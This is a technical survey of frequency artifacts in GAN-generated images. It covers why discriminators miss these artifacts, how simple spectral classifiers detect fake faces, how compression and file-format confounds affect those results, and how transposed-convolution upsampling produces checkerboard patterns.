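# Frequency artifacts in GAN images and the blind spots of the discriminator

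## GANs, their discriminators and the frequency content of images

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a pair of neural networks that train against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image and outputs the probability that it is a photograph from the training set rather than a generated image. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to raise the discriminator's output on generated images. By 2019, GANs could produce portraits of nonexistent people that could pass for photographs at a glance.

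Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*, studied portraits generated by StyleGAN, one of the leading GANs of the time. People asked to pick the real face out of a pair reportedly reached at most about 75% accuracy. A linear classifier, which only compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold, reached 100% when given the frequencies in each image instead of the pixels.

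This is odd, because the discriminator had the same job. It was a much larger network, it learned throughout training, and any difference it detected should have led to a correction in the generator. Yet a regular, easily detected pattern remained in the generated images. The same thing could happen wherever a trained model's score determines whether an output counts as realistic.

### The game and its gradient

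Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set up the training as a game over a single quantity. Write G(z) for the image that the generator makes from random numbers z, and D(x) for the discriminator's output on image x. The objective is

min over G, max over D: V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where the first average runs over photographs and the second over random inputs. The first term is high when the discriminator gives photographs a probability near 1, the second when it gives generated images a probability near 0. The discriminator's parameters move to raise V and the generator's move to lower it.

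Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator. In each step, the discriminator's parameters are moved slightly up the gradient of V, using a small batch of photographs and a batch of random inputs. The generator's parameters are then moved slightly down the gradient, using new random inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues used one discriminator step for each generator step, which requires the least computation. Training the discriminator to completion every time would take far too much computation, and the discriminator would overfit on a finite set of photographs.

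The generator never receives a photograph. Everything it learns about photographs reaches it through the discriminator, and the chain rule shows how. For one generated image x = G(z), Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, write the gradient of the generator's loss as

−(1/D(x)) · ∇ₓD(x) · J

The middle factor, ∇ₓD(x), lists for every pixel how much the discriminator's output would change if that pixel got slightly brighter. The Jacobian J lists how every pixel would change with each of the generator's parameters. So the discriminator gives a direction for changing the image, and the generator's structure determines how far its parameters can move the image in that direction.

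This formula is for a slightly altered loss, −log D(G(z)), which Goodfellow and colleagues recommended in practice. Early in training, the discriminator rejects generated images with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat there, so the generator would get almost no gradient. The altered loss has the same fixed point and a much steeper slope at the start.

### Why a perfect generator would leave every classifier at 50%

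Hold the generator fixed for a moment, and let p(x) be the probability density of photographs and q(x) that of generated images. At each image x the objective contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the ideal discriminator:

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The optimal discriminator D* gives a score of 3/4 to an image that is three times as likely among photographs (distribution p) as among generated images (distribution q). Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into the objective and got −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between p and q, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The generator therefore does best when q = p, and D* is then 1/2 for every image.

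No classifier can do better than chance when real and generated images have the same distribution. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*. With real and generated images in equal numbers, the best possible classifier picks whichever of their densities, p(x) and q(x), is larger, and its accuracy is half the integral of max(p(x), q(x)). If p and q are the same function, that integral is 1 and the accuracy is 50%. Switching from pixels to frequencies would not help, since identical distributions of images have identical distributions of spectra.

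Conversely, any classifier that beats 50% on fresh images proves that p and q differ, and its error rate gives a lower bound on the difference. *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) states that an error rate of R implies a total variation distance of at least 1 − 2R, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. An error rate near zero therefore means a distance near 1. By this measure, StyleGAN's faces and the photographs it trained on barely overlap, even though they look alike.

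This is all consistent with the theory, because its convergence proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a real generator covers only a limited family of distributions. When the generator and discriminator are both neural networks, the objective is also no longer convex in the generator's parameters or concave in the discriminator's, so, as *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes, the classical guarantees of global convergence do not hold. An output of 1/2 from an ideal discriminator would mean that the generator is perfect. But a real discriminator can also settle at 1/2 because it fails to register some difference, and nobody could tell the two situations apart from its output alone.

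### Spatial frequency, the power spectrum and the spectral profile

Spatial frequency measures how rapidly brightness rises and falls across an image. Take a row of four pixels from a smooth gradient that brightens and darkens once, with values 0, 1/2, 1, 1/2, and a row from a one-pixel checkerboard, with values 0, 1, 0, 1. Both have an average brightness of 1/2. The discrete Fourier transform rewrites each row as a sum of waves, where wave k completes k cycles across the row:

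- The gradient has a coefficient of 1/2 at k = 0 (the average), −1/4 at k = 1, and nothing at k = 2.
- The checkerboard has 1/2 at k = 0, nothing at k = 1, and −1/2 at k = 2.

The coefficient at k = 3 only mirrors the one at k = 1. Two cycles in four pixels, or one cycle every two pixels, is the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, called the Nyquist frequency. A finer wave sampled on the same grid produces the same pixel values as some coarser wave. This is called aliasing.

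For an image I with H rows and W columns the transform runs in both directions at once:

Î[k, l] = (1/HW) Σₓ Σᵧ I[x, y] · exp(−2πi(xk/H + yl/W))

Each coefficient is a complex number whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives its position. The power spectrum is the squared magnitude, S[k, l] = |Î[k, l]|². Averaging it over all directions gives the spectral profile, which has one number per frequency. In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) scale the profile's frequency axis to end at r = 1, where brightness flips at every pixel both horizontally and vertically, as on the checkerboard. Stripes that flip at every pixel in only one of these directions are at about r = 0.71, so on a square image everything beyond that point comes from patterns that vary rapidly in both directions.

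The image can be recovered exactly by inverting the full transform. The power spectrum discards the phases, and the profile also discards direction, so very different images can have the same profile. Frank and colleagues used the closely related discrete cosine transform, which uses only cosine waves and is also part of JPEG compression.

Areas of even colour need only low frequencies, while edges and fine texture need high ones. Most of a photograph changes gradually, so its power falls steeply with frequency f, roughly as 1/f². Doubling the frequency therefore cuts the power to about a quarter. Koch, Denzler and Redies (2010), in *1/f2 Characteristics and Isotropy in the Fourier Power Spectra of Visual Art*, fitted straight lines to spectral profiles on logarithmic axes and found an average slope of −2.03 for 208 photographs of natural scenes. The exponent barely changed when the vision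 researcher Daniel Ruderman reduced greyscale photographs to pure black and white, in an experiment described in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025).

The exponent that describes how quickly power falls with frequency varies between sets of images. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) reports an exponent of 2.45 for 100,000 images at 512 by 512 pixels, while Koch and colleagues found a slope of −3.54 for 3,313 photographs of faces, which GAN research often uses. A tenfold rise in frequency cuts the power by a factor of 100 at an exponent of 2, and by a factor of about 3,500 at 3.54. Random pixel noise has a flat spectrum, which *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) plots beside that of a natural image. Noise too faint to see can therefore have much more power than the photograph itself at the highest frequencies.

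### How the networks change resolution

Both networks consist mostly of convolutions. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image or a feature map (the grid of numbers that an earlier layer produced) and at each position outputs the weighted sum of the values underneath. Upsampling increases the resolution, usually by a factor of two, and has to fill in the new values. Downsampling reduces the resolution, for instance by averaging neighbouring values or skipping positions.

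A generator alternates convolutions with upsampling. In one generator that Schwarz and colleagues used for 64 by 64 pixel images, a 4 by 4 grid doubles in width and height four times. The discriminator shrinks the image back to a 4 by 4 grid and then computes its output. Frank and colleagues trace the frequency pattern to the generator's upsampling, but that doesn't explain why training leaves the pattern in place.

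### Three ways an artifact can survive training

A spectral artifact is a regular difference between the power spectra of generated and real images. It can persist after training for three reasons: the discriminator discards the information, it keeps the information but gives it little weight, or it detects the difference but the generator fails to respond. Only the first two are blind spots of the discriminator, and both show up in ∇ₓD(x), the pixel-by-pixel direction it supplies to the generator. In the third case, that direction is right and the problem is in the generator's Jacobian J, or in how training combines J with ∇ₓD(x).

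Downsampling can erase high-frequency information. Suppose a network's first step replaces every two-by-two block of pixels with its average. Each block of a one-pixel checkerboard averages to 1/2, so the result is the same flat grey that a plain grey image would give. Skipping every second row and column also loses the pattern, leaving an image that is all black or all white. No later layer can recover the checkerboard, and the gradient has no component that would remove it. Chen and colleagues argue that standard discriminators lose high frequencies in this way. However, real networks usually apply convolutions before they first downsample, and a convolution followed by a nonlinear step can convert a fine checkerboard into a steady signal that survives averaging, so downsampling does not always cause this loss.

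A training objective can underweight high frequencies without losing any information about them if the images have a steep spectrum. Schwarz and colleagues explain this with Parseval's theorem, by which the sum of squared errors over pixels equals, up to a constant, the sum of squared errors over frequencies. If the top frequencies hold a thousandth of the power of lower ones, a model can get them entirely wrong and add almost nothing to its total error. The theorem applies to a squared pixel loss, and a discriminator computes something more complicated, so for GANs the argument is only suggestive. It does raise the question of whether a discriminator that misses high frequencies does so because they are high or because they are weak. Ordinary photographs can't settle this because their high frequencies are also weak, so a test needs artificial images with strong high frequencies.

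Discarding and underweighting also require different tests. One can add the artifact to photographs and check whether the discriminator's score changes. If it hardly does, one can train a new classifier to detect the artifact from the discriminator's internal features. If the classifier succeeds, the discriminator kept the information but gave it little weight. Failure suggests that the discriminator discarded the information, although the classifier may have been too weak to find it.

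The remaining possibility is that the discriminator detects the artifacts but the generator doesn't learn to remove them. In *Discriminator Rejection Sampling*, Azadi, Olsson and colleagues (2018) offered several reasons why useful information might remain in the discriminator at the end of training without reaching the generator. Both networks have finite capacity, producing a distribution may be harder than detecting flaws in an imitation of it, and training may stop too soon.

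They then used the information left in the discriminator to filter the generator's output. For an ideal discriminator, the ratio p(x)/q(x) equals D(x)/(1 − D(x)), so one can draw images from a finished generator and keep each with a probability proportional to that ratio. On a toy problem with 25 clusters of points, an adapted version of this filter raised the share of good samples from 70% to 90%. On a GAN they trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it lowered the FID from 18.21 to 17.14. FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, runs real and generated images through a pretrained network, fits a Gaussian distribution to each set of features and measures the distance between the two distributions, so lower is better.

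The generator had therefore left errors that its own discriminator could help to find. It is less clear how far this shows that the generator failed to respond to the discriminator. For the ImageNet test, Azadi and colleagues trained an extra layer on top of the finished discriminator, using 10,000 images of each kind. Such a layer can extract information that may have had little effect on the discriminator's score during training. The better FID is also weak evidence about fine patterns because, as Chen and colleagues point out, the network used to compute FID also loses some of the high frequencies.

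## How easily simple classifiers tell GAN images from photographs

In 2019 and 2020, five research groups trained classifiers to separate generated images from photographs, and all five found it far easier than the images' appearance had suggested. Three groups used classifiers that can't learn their own features: a linear classifier, a vote among the most similar training examples, and a support vector machine, which draws the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups of points. The other two used standard image-recognition networks, which are large and "simple" only in the sense that nobody had designed them for this task. All of these classifiers had an advantage over a discriminator, because the generator was already trained and its images no longer changed while the classifier learned.

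### A linear classifier on a million frequencies

Frank and colleagues took 16,000 photographs from StyleGAN's training set and 16,000 faces from the trained generator. They used 10,000 of each for training, 1,000 for tuning and 5,000 for testing. Their classifier was ridge regression, a linear classifier with a penalty on large weights. It classified 75.78% of the 10,000 test images correctly from their pixels, and all of them correctly from the coefficients of their cosine transform.

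For images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, such a classifier has at least a million weights to fit. With only 20,000 training images, it could separate the training set perfectly even if there were no pattern to find, so only the test images count as evidence. It made no errors on 10,000 test images, so its true accuracy is above 99.9% with high confidence, at least for images from the same two sources.

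The gain must come from what Frank and colleagues did after the cosine transform, when they took the logarithm of each coefficient's size and rescaled each result to the same average and spread. The transform alone can't explain the gain because it is linear and reversible, so any weighted sum of coefficients is also a weighted sum of pixels. The logarithm helps with a faint grid whose coefficient changes from +0.01 to −0.01 when the grid shifts by a pixel between images. The coefficient averages zero over many images, so a weighted sum misses it, but its logarithm stays the same because its size is always 0.01. The rescaling then puts weak high frequencies on the same scale as strong low ones.

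The linear classifier did less well at lower resolution, reaching 85.96% on 256 by 256 pixel bedroom images from a standard StyleGAN, though a small convolutional network still reached 100%.

Frank and colleagues used that same small network to identify which of four GANs had produced an image, with photographs as a fifth class and 150,000 images per class. It has about 170,000 parameters, 1.9% of the roughly 9 million in a larger network that works on pixels. On bedrooms, the small network scored 99.64% with frequencies and the larger one 98.33%, while on celebrity faces the larger network was slightly ahead, with 99.70% against 99.07%. With pixels, the small network still scored 98.95% on bedrooms. Frequencies helped most when training data was limited. With a fifth of the training images, the small network's accuracy on bedrooms fell to 85.82% with pixels but only to 99.14% with frequencies.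 So a network that receives pixels, as a discriminator does, can learn to tell these images apart, but it needs more examples than one that receives frequencies.

### A few numbers per image

The spectral profile throws away most of an image, and two groups found that the rest was often enough. Dzanic, Shah and Witherden (2019), in *Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies in Deep Network Generated Images*, reduced each image to two numbers. They averaged the magnitude of the Fourier coefficients over all directions and fitted a curve to the last quarter of the frequency range:

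c(r) ≈ b₁ · (r / 0.75)^b₂, for r from 0.75 to 1

Here b₁ gives the strength of the high frequencies and b₂ how fast they fade. In photographs the curve at first fell roughly as r⁻⁴. In most of the generated images it was nearly flat, with an exponent smaller than 1 in magnitude. StyleGAN2 was an exception at this threshold, but its curve also flattened nearer the end of the range. To classify a new image, Dzanic and colleagues took a majority vote among the five training images with the closest values of b₁ and b₂. On uncompressed faces of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, this method was right 99.2% of the time.

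Their abstract pairs that figure with "as few as 8 training examples", which is easy to misread. The photographs and most of the generators each supplied 100 images for training and 900 for testing. The eight examples came from VQ-VAE2, an autoencoder rather than a GAN, which had nine test images. Dzanic and colleagues duplicated both sets to match the size of the others.

Durall, Keuper and Keuper (2020), in *Watch your Up-Convolution*, gave the whole profile, up to several hundred numbers, to a support vector machine. Their high-resolution collection had 20,000 photographs from two public face datasets and 20,000 generated faces from two websites. Accuracy was 100% whether they used 4,000 images or 20. But they always set aside a fifth for testing, so the smallest experiment had 16 training images and four test images. Random guessing would get all four right one time in 16. The largest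 experiment had 800 test images, and a perfect score on that many implies an accuracy above 99%.

Durall and colleagues also sorted the profiles into two clusters without using labels. This separated real from generated images with 82% accuracy on the high-resolution faces and 96% on smaller faces from four older GANs. On manipulated video faces of about 80 by 80 pixels, the supervised classifier was only 85% accurate per frame.

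Such a classifier is also easy to fool. Dzanic and colleagues rescaled the high frequencies of a generated image to follow the curve of a real one, and their classifier then labeled it a photograph, even though it looked no different. The two numbers show that the distributions of real and generated images differ, but they would be a poor forensic tool against anyone who knew about them.

### From one generator to another

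A classifier could reach 100% accuracy on one GAN by learning a quirk of that network. Testing it on images from elsewhere is one way to check. In *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019) worked with CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, such as a zebra into a horse. They trained a standard network, ResNet-34, on one of 14 categories and tested it on all 14. They gave one version pixels and the other the logarithm of the spectrum, without the phases.

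When trained on horses, the spectral classifier averaged 92.9% accuracy and the pixel classifier 81.2%. The spectral classifier did better for 11 of the 14 training categories, but some of the gaps are misleading. The pixel classifiers trained on three styles of painting matched one another's accuracy exactly on every test category, as if each gave the same answer to every image. Their training had probably failed, so their results are weak evidence about what pixels contain.

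The other three categories were apples, oranges and building facades. Zhang and colleagues note that the original images in these categories had been heavily compressed and had little high-frequency content. The spectral classifier trained on apples scored 100% on apples and 57.1% on average, so it had probably learned something about those files that didn't apply to other categories.

When tested on GANs other than CycleGAN, the horse-trained spectral classifier scored 100% on StarGAN, whose generator is similar to CycleGAN's, and 50.3% on GauGAN, whose generator upsamples differently. It had learned a pattern shared by one family of generators, which was no use for detecting images from GANs outside that family.

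Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, found that a classifier trained on pixels transferred much more widely. They trained another standard network, ResNet-50, on 720,000 images, half of them photographs and half from ProGAN, an older GAN than StyleGAN. They tested it on 11 image-generating networks, some of which were not GANs. They measured average precision, which is 100% if every generated image gets a higher score than every photograph and about 50% if the scores are random. Average precision is calculated without choosing a threshold, so a classifier can do well on it and still mislabel many images at any threshold fixed in advance.

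The network initially scored 96.3% on StyleGAN, 72.2% on BigGAN and 67.0% on GauGAN. When Wang and colleagues randomly blurred and JPEG-compressed the training images, its scores rose to 88.2% on BigGAN and 98.1% on GauGAN. But its score fell from 93.6% to 63.9% on images from a network that sharpens low-resolution photographs, presumably because those images differ from real ones only in fine detail, which blurring removes. A version trained with lighter blurring and compression scored 99.1% on StyleGAN2, which came out after they had written the paper.

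Zhang's spectral classifier did poorly on this wider test. The version trained on CycleGAN averaged 73.2%, below the 77.6% of its pixel counterpart, and was close to chance on StyleGAN. Frank and Holz (2021), in *[RE] CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, rebuilt Wang's experiment from scratch and confirmed the main results. They also trained a ResNet-50 on cosine-transform coefficients. Its mean average precision ranged from 74.5% to 82.4%, depending on how they prepared the training images, against 86.0% to 91.2% for the pixel version. The comparison somewhat favours pixels, since the pixel network was pretrained on ImageNet and the spectral one had no pretraining. The results for single generators also depended heavily on the training images. On GauGAN, the spectral network scored 96.0% against the pixel network's 73.5% when both had trained on unaltered images,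 but 43.9% against 95.9% when both had trained with JPEG compression. On CycleGAN, it scored below the pixel network every time.

The spectrum makes images from a known generator very easy to detect, but no single spectral pattern identifies all GAN images. Wang's results also suggest that classifiers can detect more than a high-frequency pattern. Averaged spectra of ProGAN's images show few of the regular dots and lines that other GANs leave, yet the classifier scored 100% on ProGAN, even after blurring and compression.

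### Compression, blur and noise

Editing or compressing the images makes most of the spectral classifiers fail badly. Frank and colleagues' small network scored 99.64% on unchanged bedroom images, and they then tested it after changing about half of the images at random.

| Change to about half the images | Accuracy after training on unchanged images | Accuracy after training on similarly changed images |
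|---|---|---|
| Blur | 61.42% | 93.61% |
| Cropping, then enlarging | 83.52% | 98.83% |
| JPEG compression at quality 10 to 75 | 71.86% | 94.83% |
| Random noise | 48.99% | 89.56% |

These averages understate the damage because the unchanged half of the images alone should contribute almost 50 percentage points. The network therefore misclassified nearly every noisy image and more than half of the compressed ones. The noise was faint, with a standard deviation of about 2 to 4.5 brightness levels out of 255, but strong enough to swamp the weak high frequencies of a photograph.

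JPEG compression makes GAN images harder to detect because it stores high frequencies coarsely or drops them. At JPEG quality 95, a common default, the accuracy of Dzanic and colleagues' two-number classifier fell from 99.2% to 94.4%. At quality 85, it fell to 83.9%, and the spectra of StyleGAN's images were almost the same as those of compressed photographs. Accuracy was also lower, at 88.8%, on uncompressed images of 256 by 256 pixels.

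The accuracy of Zhang's classifier trained on horse images dropped from 92.9% to 48.1% under JPEG compression and to 74.8% under resizing. Retraining on processed images raised these figures to 89.3% and 97.3%. It is suspicious that the accuracy on resized images ended up above the original 92.9%. Zhang and colleagues describe compressing and resizing the fake images, and if they left the photographs alone, the retrained classifier could have learned to recognise resizing. Frank and colleagues processed both photographs and generated images, so the accuracy they recovered is better evidence that some of the artifact survives.

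Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Frequency Bias Matters*, link this fragility to the failures of transfer. They trained four standard networks on photographs and ProGAN faces, then repeated the training with the high frequencies filtered out. Accuracy on ProGAN fell, as expected, but two of the networks, ResNet18 and Xception, did clearly better on StyleGAN and on compressed or noisy images. In a separate experiment, a small network improved on both until about the sixth pass through the data and then got worse, while presumably still improving on its training images. They argue that detectors overfit the high-frequency differences in their training set, which are easy to learn but change with the generator or with any later processing.

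This is a serious weakness for someone checking pictures on social media. It doesn't explain why the discriminator misses the artifact, though, because during training the discriminator receives images directly from the generator, without compression and with the artifact at full strength.

### Differences in file format and size

The classifiers may have been detecting differences in compression and image size rather than traces of a generator. Photographs usually come from cameras and websites as JPEG files of many sizes, while researchers usually save generated images without loss and at one fixed size.

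In *Fake or JPEG?*, Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) showed that a detector can treat JPEG compression as a sign that an image is real. They studied GenImage, a large benchmark that has its photographs in JPEG and its generated images in the lossless PNG format. Compressing the generated images made detectors classify them as real, but compression could also have done this by destroying the generation artifacts. So they tested a detector trained on images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator, on uncompressed photographs of faces. It classified 80.45% of them as real, rising to 94.84% after mild compression at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Photographs have no generation artifacts to destroy, so the detector must have been responding to the compression itself.

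When Grommelt and colleagues matched the compression and size of real and generated images, detectors trained on one generator scored more than 11 percentage points higher on images from others. The mismatch had inflated the detectors' performance on familiar data and kept them from learning more general traces of image generation.

Even StyleGAN faces, the subject of the most striking result, appear in a dataset with a confound. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 faces from a website that asks visitors to pick the real one of two. All are JPEG files, but the settings differ so much between real and generated faces that the file header alone separates them, so a perfect score on these files would not be evidence about StyleGAN.

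How much this undermines the results of 2019 and 2020 depends on when the images were processed. If photographs were compressed before the GAN trained on them, the generator should have imitated the compression traces, and a classifier that notices their absence has still found something the discriminator failed to correct. The confound arises when one class goes through extra processing after training. Frank and colleagues correctly compared StyleGAN's output with photographs from its own training set. Wang and colleagues also used each network's training photographs, prepared as each method prescribed. According to Grommelt and colleagues, most of those photographs had been JPEG files at some point, so Wang's classifier could have learned partly to detect missing compression traces. That would still be a blind spot of the discriminator, but upsampling would not be the cause.

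Durall's result on high-resolution faces is less reliable because the photographs and the fakes came from different collections, which may have been processed differently. Their test on smaller faces is more convincing because they trained the four GANs themselves on the same photographs they used for comparison. In Dzanic's low-resolution test, the photographs show cats, while some of the generated images show human faces or other animals, so the subject could account for part of the difference.

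### Spectral classifiers on newer images

Most image generators since then have been diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. According to *LoRC* (2026), several studies found much weaker frequency patterns in diffusion images than in GAN images. In *Frequency-Domain AI-Generated Image Detection*, Roy and Minu (2026) studied classifiers that receive only the spectrum. They used 16,000 photographs and 16,000 images from five text-to-image models, including Midjourney v6, DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 3. A compact standard network reached 84.64%, and their best variant reached 85.51%. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about the newest generators.

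The 85% figure could be too high or too low. Roy and Minu shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, which removes the highest frequencies, where GAN artifacts were most visible. But shrinking can leave different marks on images that started at different sizes, and Grommelt and colleagues found that detectors respond to size. In any case, a network far larger than a ridge regression model now misclassifies about one image in seven, after training on the same five generators.

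Other recent detectors are still sensitive to image processing. *BIAS-ID* (2026) measured how detector scores shift when the same image is compressed or resized. The scores from SPAI, which learns what the spectra of real photographs look like, shifted more with the newer WebP format than with JPEG and tended to be higher for enlarged images.

The confounds don't explain all of the detectors' success, however. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) examined detectors that need no training on fakes. On the original GenImage files, heavy compression seemed to improve one of them because of the mismatch between JPEG and PNG. Giving all images the same light compression halved that apparent gain. The ranking of generators by how easy they were to detect stayed the same. It should have changed if file format had been the only signal.

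A cleaner test compares photographs with fakes made from them. In *Reduce the Artifact Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) used networks to reconstruct each photograph, so that the real and fake versions had the same subject, size and format. They used the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, which compresses an image and decodes it again, and, separately, SRGAN, a GAN that restores detail to reduced images. Detectors trained on the autoencoder's copies worked better on diffusion images, and those trained on SRGAN's copies worked better on GAN images. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) likewise found that detectors rely on traces the decoder leaves across the whole picture. Generating networks therefore leave detectable traces even when real and fake images share a format and size, and the traces of a GAN differ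 from those of a diffusion model.

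## The view that upsampling in the generator causes the artifacts

One explanation of the spectral artifacts is that upsampling leaves a regular pattern in the image, and the generator's later filters are too limited to remove it. The discriminator might then detect the pattern, but its feedback would not enable the generator to remove it.

There is strong evidence that upsampling creates a pattern. It is harder to show that training can't remove the pattern, because the generator learns most of the filters involved and could in principle learn to cancel it.

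### Uneven overlap

The pattern is visible as a faint checkerboard, which Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016) traced to transposed convolution in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*. A transposed convolution layer multiplies a copy of its filter by each value in the smaller input grid, places the copies at a fixed spacing called the stride, and adds them where they overlap. Doubling the resolution takes a stride of 2, so if the filter is three positions wide, each copy overlaps the next by one position.

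Pons, Pascual and colleagues (2020), in *Upsampling artifacts in neural audio synthesis*, give the simplest case. Feed a row of ones into a filter made of three ones, and away from the ends the output is

1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, …

The input is flat, but the output alternates at every position, which is the highest frequency the grid can represent. In an image, the unevenness multiplies across rows and columns, so some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others.

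Overlap is uneven whenever the stride doesn't divide the filter size. A filter of size 4 with a stride of 2 gives every pixel the same number of contributions, but it can still produce the pattern. If its weights are a, b, c and d, a row of ones produces output that alternates between a + c and b + d, so the pattern is absent only when these sums are equal. Sugawara, Shiota and Kiya (2018), in *Super-Resolution using Convolutional Neural Networks without Any Checkerboard Artifacts*, give the general rule that the weights feeding each output position must have the same sum. At the same stride, a filter of size 3 with weights 1/2, 1, 1/2 meets this rule despite its uneven overlap, and it performs linear interpolation.

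So the network could learn to avoid checkerboards, but Odena and colleagues describe this as difficult because a layer combines many channels and the rule excludes most filters. Trained networks often fail to do it. Sugawara and colleagues trained small networks, without a discriminator, to enlarge photographs by a factor of four. After 200,000 steps, the ones with transposed convolution still produced checkerboards. The pattern was mild when the loss was squared pixel error and stronger when the loss compared features from a pretrained network.

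### The pattern before training

Odena and colleagues also looked at images from untrained generators with random weights. Generators with transposed convolution in the last layer, or in the last two, already produced the pattern. After training, the generator with two such layers produced patterns that repeated every two and every four pixels, and the generator with one produced only the two-pixel pattern. A third generator, which upsampled by copying neighbouring values, produced no visible pattern before or after training.

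*Checkerboard artifact free sub-pixel convolution* (Aitken, Ledig et al., 2017) explains why the pattern appears before training even when the overlap is uniform. When a layer doubles the resolution, four separate sets of weights produce the four pixels of each two-by-two block. Random initialization draws each set independently, so the same input gives four different values, and the differences repeat in every block. Starting all four sets with identical weights removes the pattern at initialization.

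The pattern is present before adversarial training begins, so that training can't have created it. But this doesn't explain why the pattern remains afterward, since training corrects most of an untrained generator's other errors. In some networks, training largely removes the pattern too. Aitken and colleagues trained image-enlarging networks for eight million steps on squared error, and filters that had started out very different ended up looking alike.

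Pons and colleagues found something similar in networks that separate a song into vocals, bass, drums and the rest. A network with transposed convolution scored 5.35 decibels, where higher is better, and a version modified to start with much weaker tones scored 5.37, so the stronger tones at the start made almost no difference to the score. In informal listening, tones could still be heard after training, mostly in silent passages and in sounds unlike the training data. For all these networks, there was a correct answer to compare the output with, but there is none for a GAN's generator.

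### How zero insertion copies the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues worked out what happens to the frequencies. Their starting point is that a transposed convolution gives the same result as inserting zeros between the values and then applying an ordinary convolution. Take the two-value signal (1, 3). Its Fourier transform, this time without dividing by the length, consists of the sum 1 + 3 = 4 and the difference 1 − 3 = −2. Here is the transform after two ways of doubling the length:

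| Signal | Values | Transform |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 3 | 4, −2 |
| Zeros inserted | 1, 0, 3, 0 | 4, −2, 4, −2 |
| Neighbours copied | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 8, −2 + 2i, 0, −2 − 2i |

Inserting zeros repeats the original transform. The proof for a signal of any length N takes two steps. The zeros add nothing to the sum, and the value x(n) now sits at position 2n in a signal of length 2N, so

X′(k) = Σₙ x(n) · exp(−2πi · k · 2n / 2N) = Σₙ x(n) · exp(−2πi · kn / N)

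For k below N, X′(k) is the original coefficient X(k). For larger k, we can write k = k′ + N. Each term then gains a factor exp(−2πi · n), which equals 1 because n is a whole number, so X′(k) = X(k′).

The second copy begins at k = N, the Nyquist frequency of the longer signal. Its first coefficient is the sum of all the values, which in most images is by far the largest coefficient because it reflects average brightness. Zero insertion therefore puts a copy of the image's strongest component at the frequency where photographs have almost no power. A strong component at that frequency makes pixel values alternate from one position to the next, so the copied spectrum and the checkerboard are two descriptions of the same artifact.

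Each later upsampling layer copies the artifacts left by earlier ones. When a layer doubles the image's width and height, a pattern that repeated every two pixels repeats every four. Zhang and colleagues found this four-pixel pattern in a face from a generator with two upsampling layers. The image's spectrum, plotted with zero frequency at the centre, had bright spots at one quarter and three quarters of its width and height, which correspond to half the Nyquist frequency.

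### What the next filter has to do

A convolution multiplies each coefficient of the transform by the filter's response at that frequency. Copying neighbours is the same as inserting zeros and applying the fixed filter (1, 1), whose responses at the four frequencies are 2, 1 − i, 0 and 1 + i. Multiplying these by 4, −2, 4 and −2 gives the last row of the table. The response at the highest frequency is 0, which removes the copy of the average.

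For any filter with a stride of 2, the response at the Nyquist frequency is the sum of every second weight minus the sum of the others. A filter that follows the equal-sums rule of Sugawara and colleagues therefore blocks the copied average. The filter of three ones breaks the rule. Its response is 3 at zero frequency and 1 at the Nyquist frequency, so the alternation is a third as strong as the average, as in the sequence 1, 2, 1, 2, which swings by 0.5 around an average of 1.5.

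The copy fills the whole upper half of the spectrum, so it is harder to remove than a single frequency. *Improving Feature Stability during Upsampling* (Agnihotri, Grabinski and Keuper, 2023) describes the ideal filter, which passes every frequency the smaller grid could hold and blocks all higher ones. Its weights follow sin(πx)/(πx), which shrinks with distance but never stays at zero, so the filter is infinitely wide. Real filters can only approximate it, and narrow ones do so poorly. Linear interpolation suppresses much of the copy but also weakens fine detail that belongs in the image. Zhang and colleagues point out that a filter that removes too much blurs the image, which makes it easy to tell from a photograph.

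Even the ideal filter would only empty the upper half of the spectrum, where photographs have some power. In *Spatial Frequency Bias in Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Khayatkhoei and Elgammal (2020) raise this objection to the account based on copied spectra. They argue that if upsampling put no power into the new frequencies, the next filter would have nothing to shape into fine detail. In their view, the generator makes texture from the copy, and the problem is that small filters shape it badly.

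### The same peaks after different training runs

If the architecture causes the pattern, the pattern should stay at the same frequencies when the same network is trained on other data. *A Fourier Explanation of AI-music Artifacts* (2025) tests this in audio, where transposed convolutions are common. It compares four training runs of DAC, a network that compresses and reconstructs sound. Two runs used the same music with different random seeds, and the other two used different music collections. The spectral peaks appeared at the same frequencies in all four runs, with slightly different heights.

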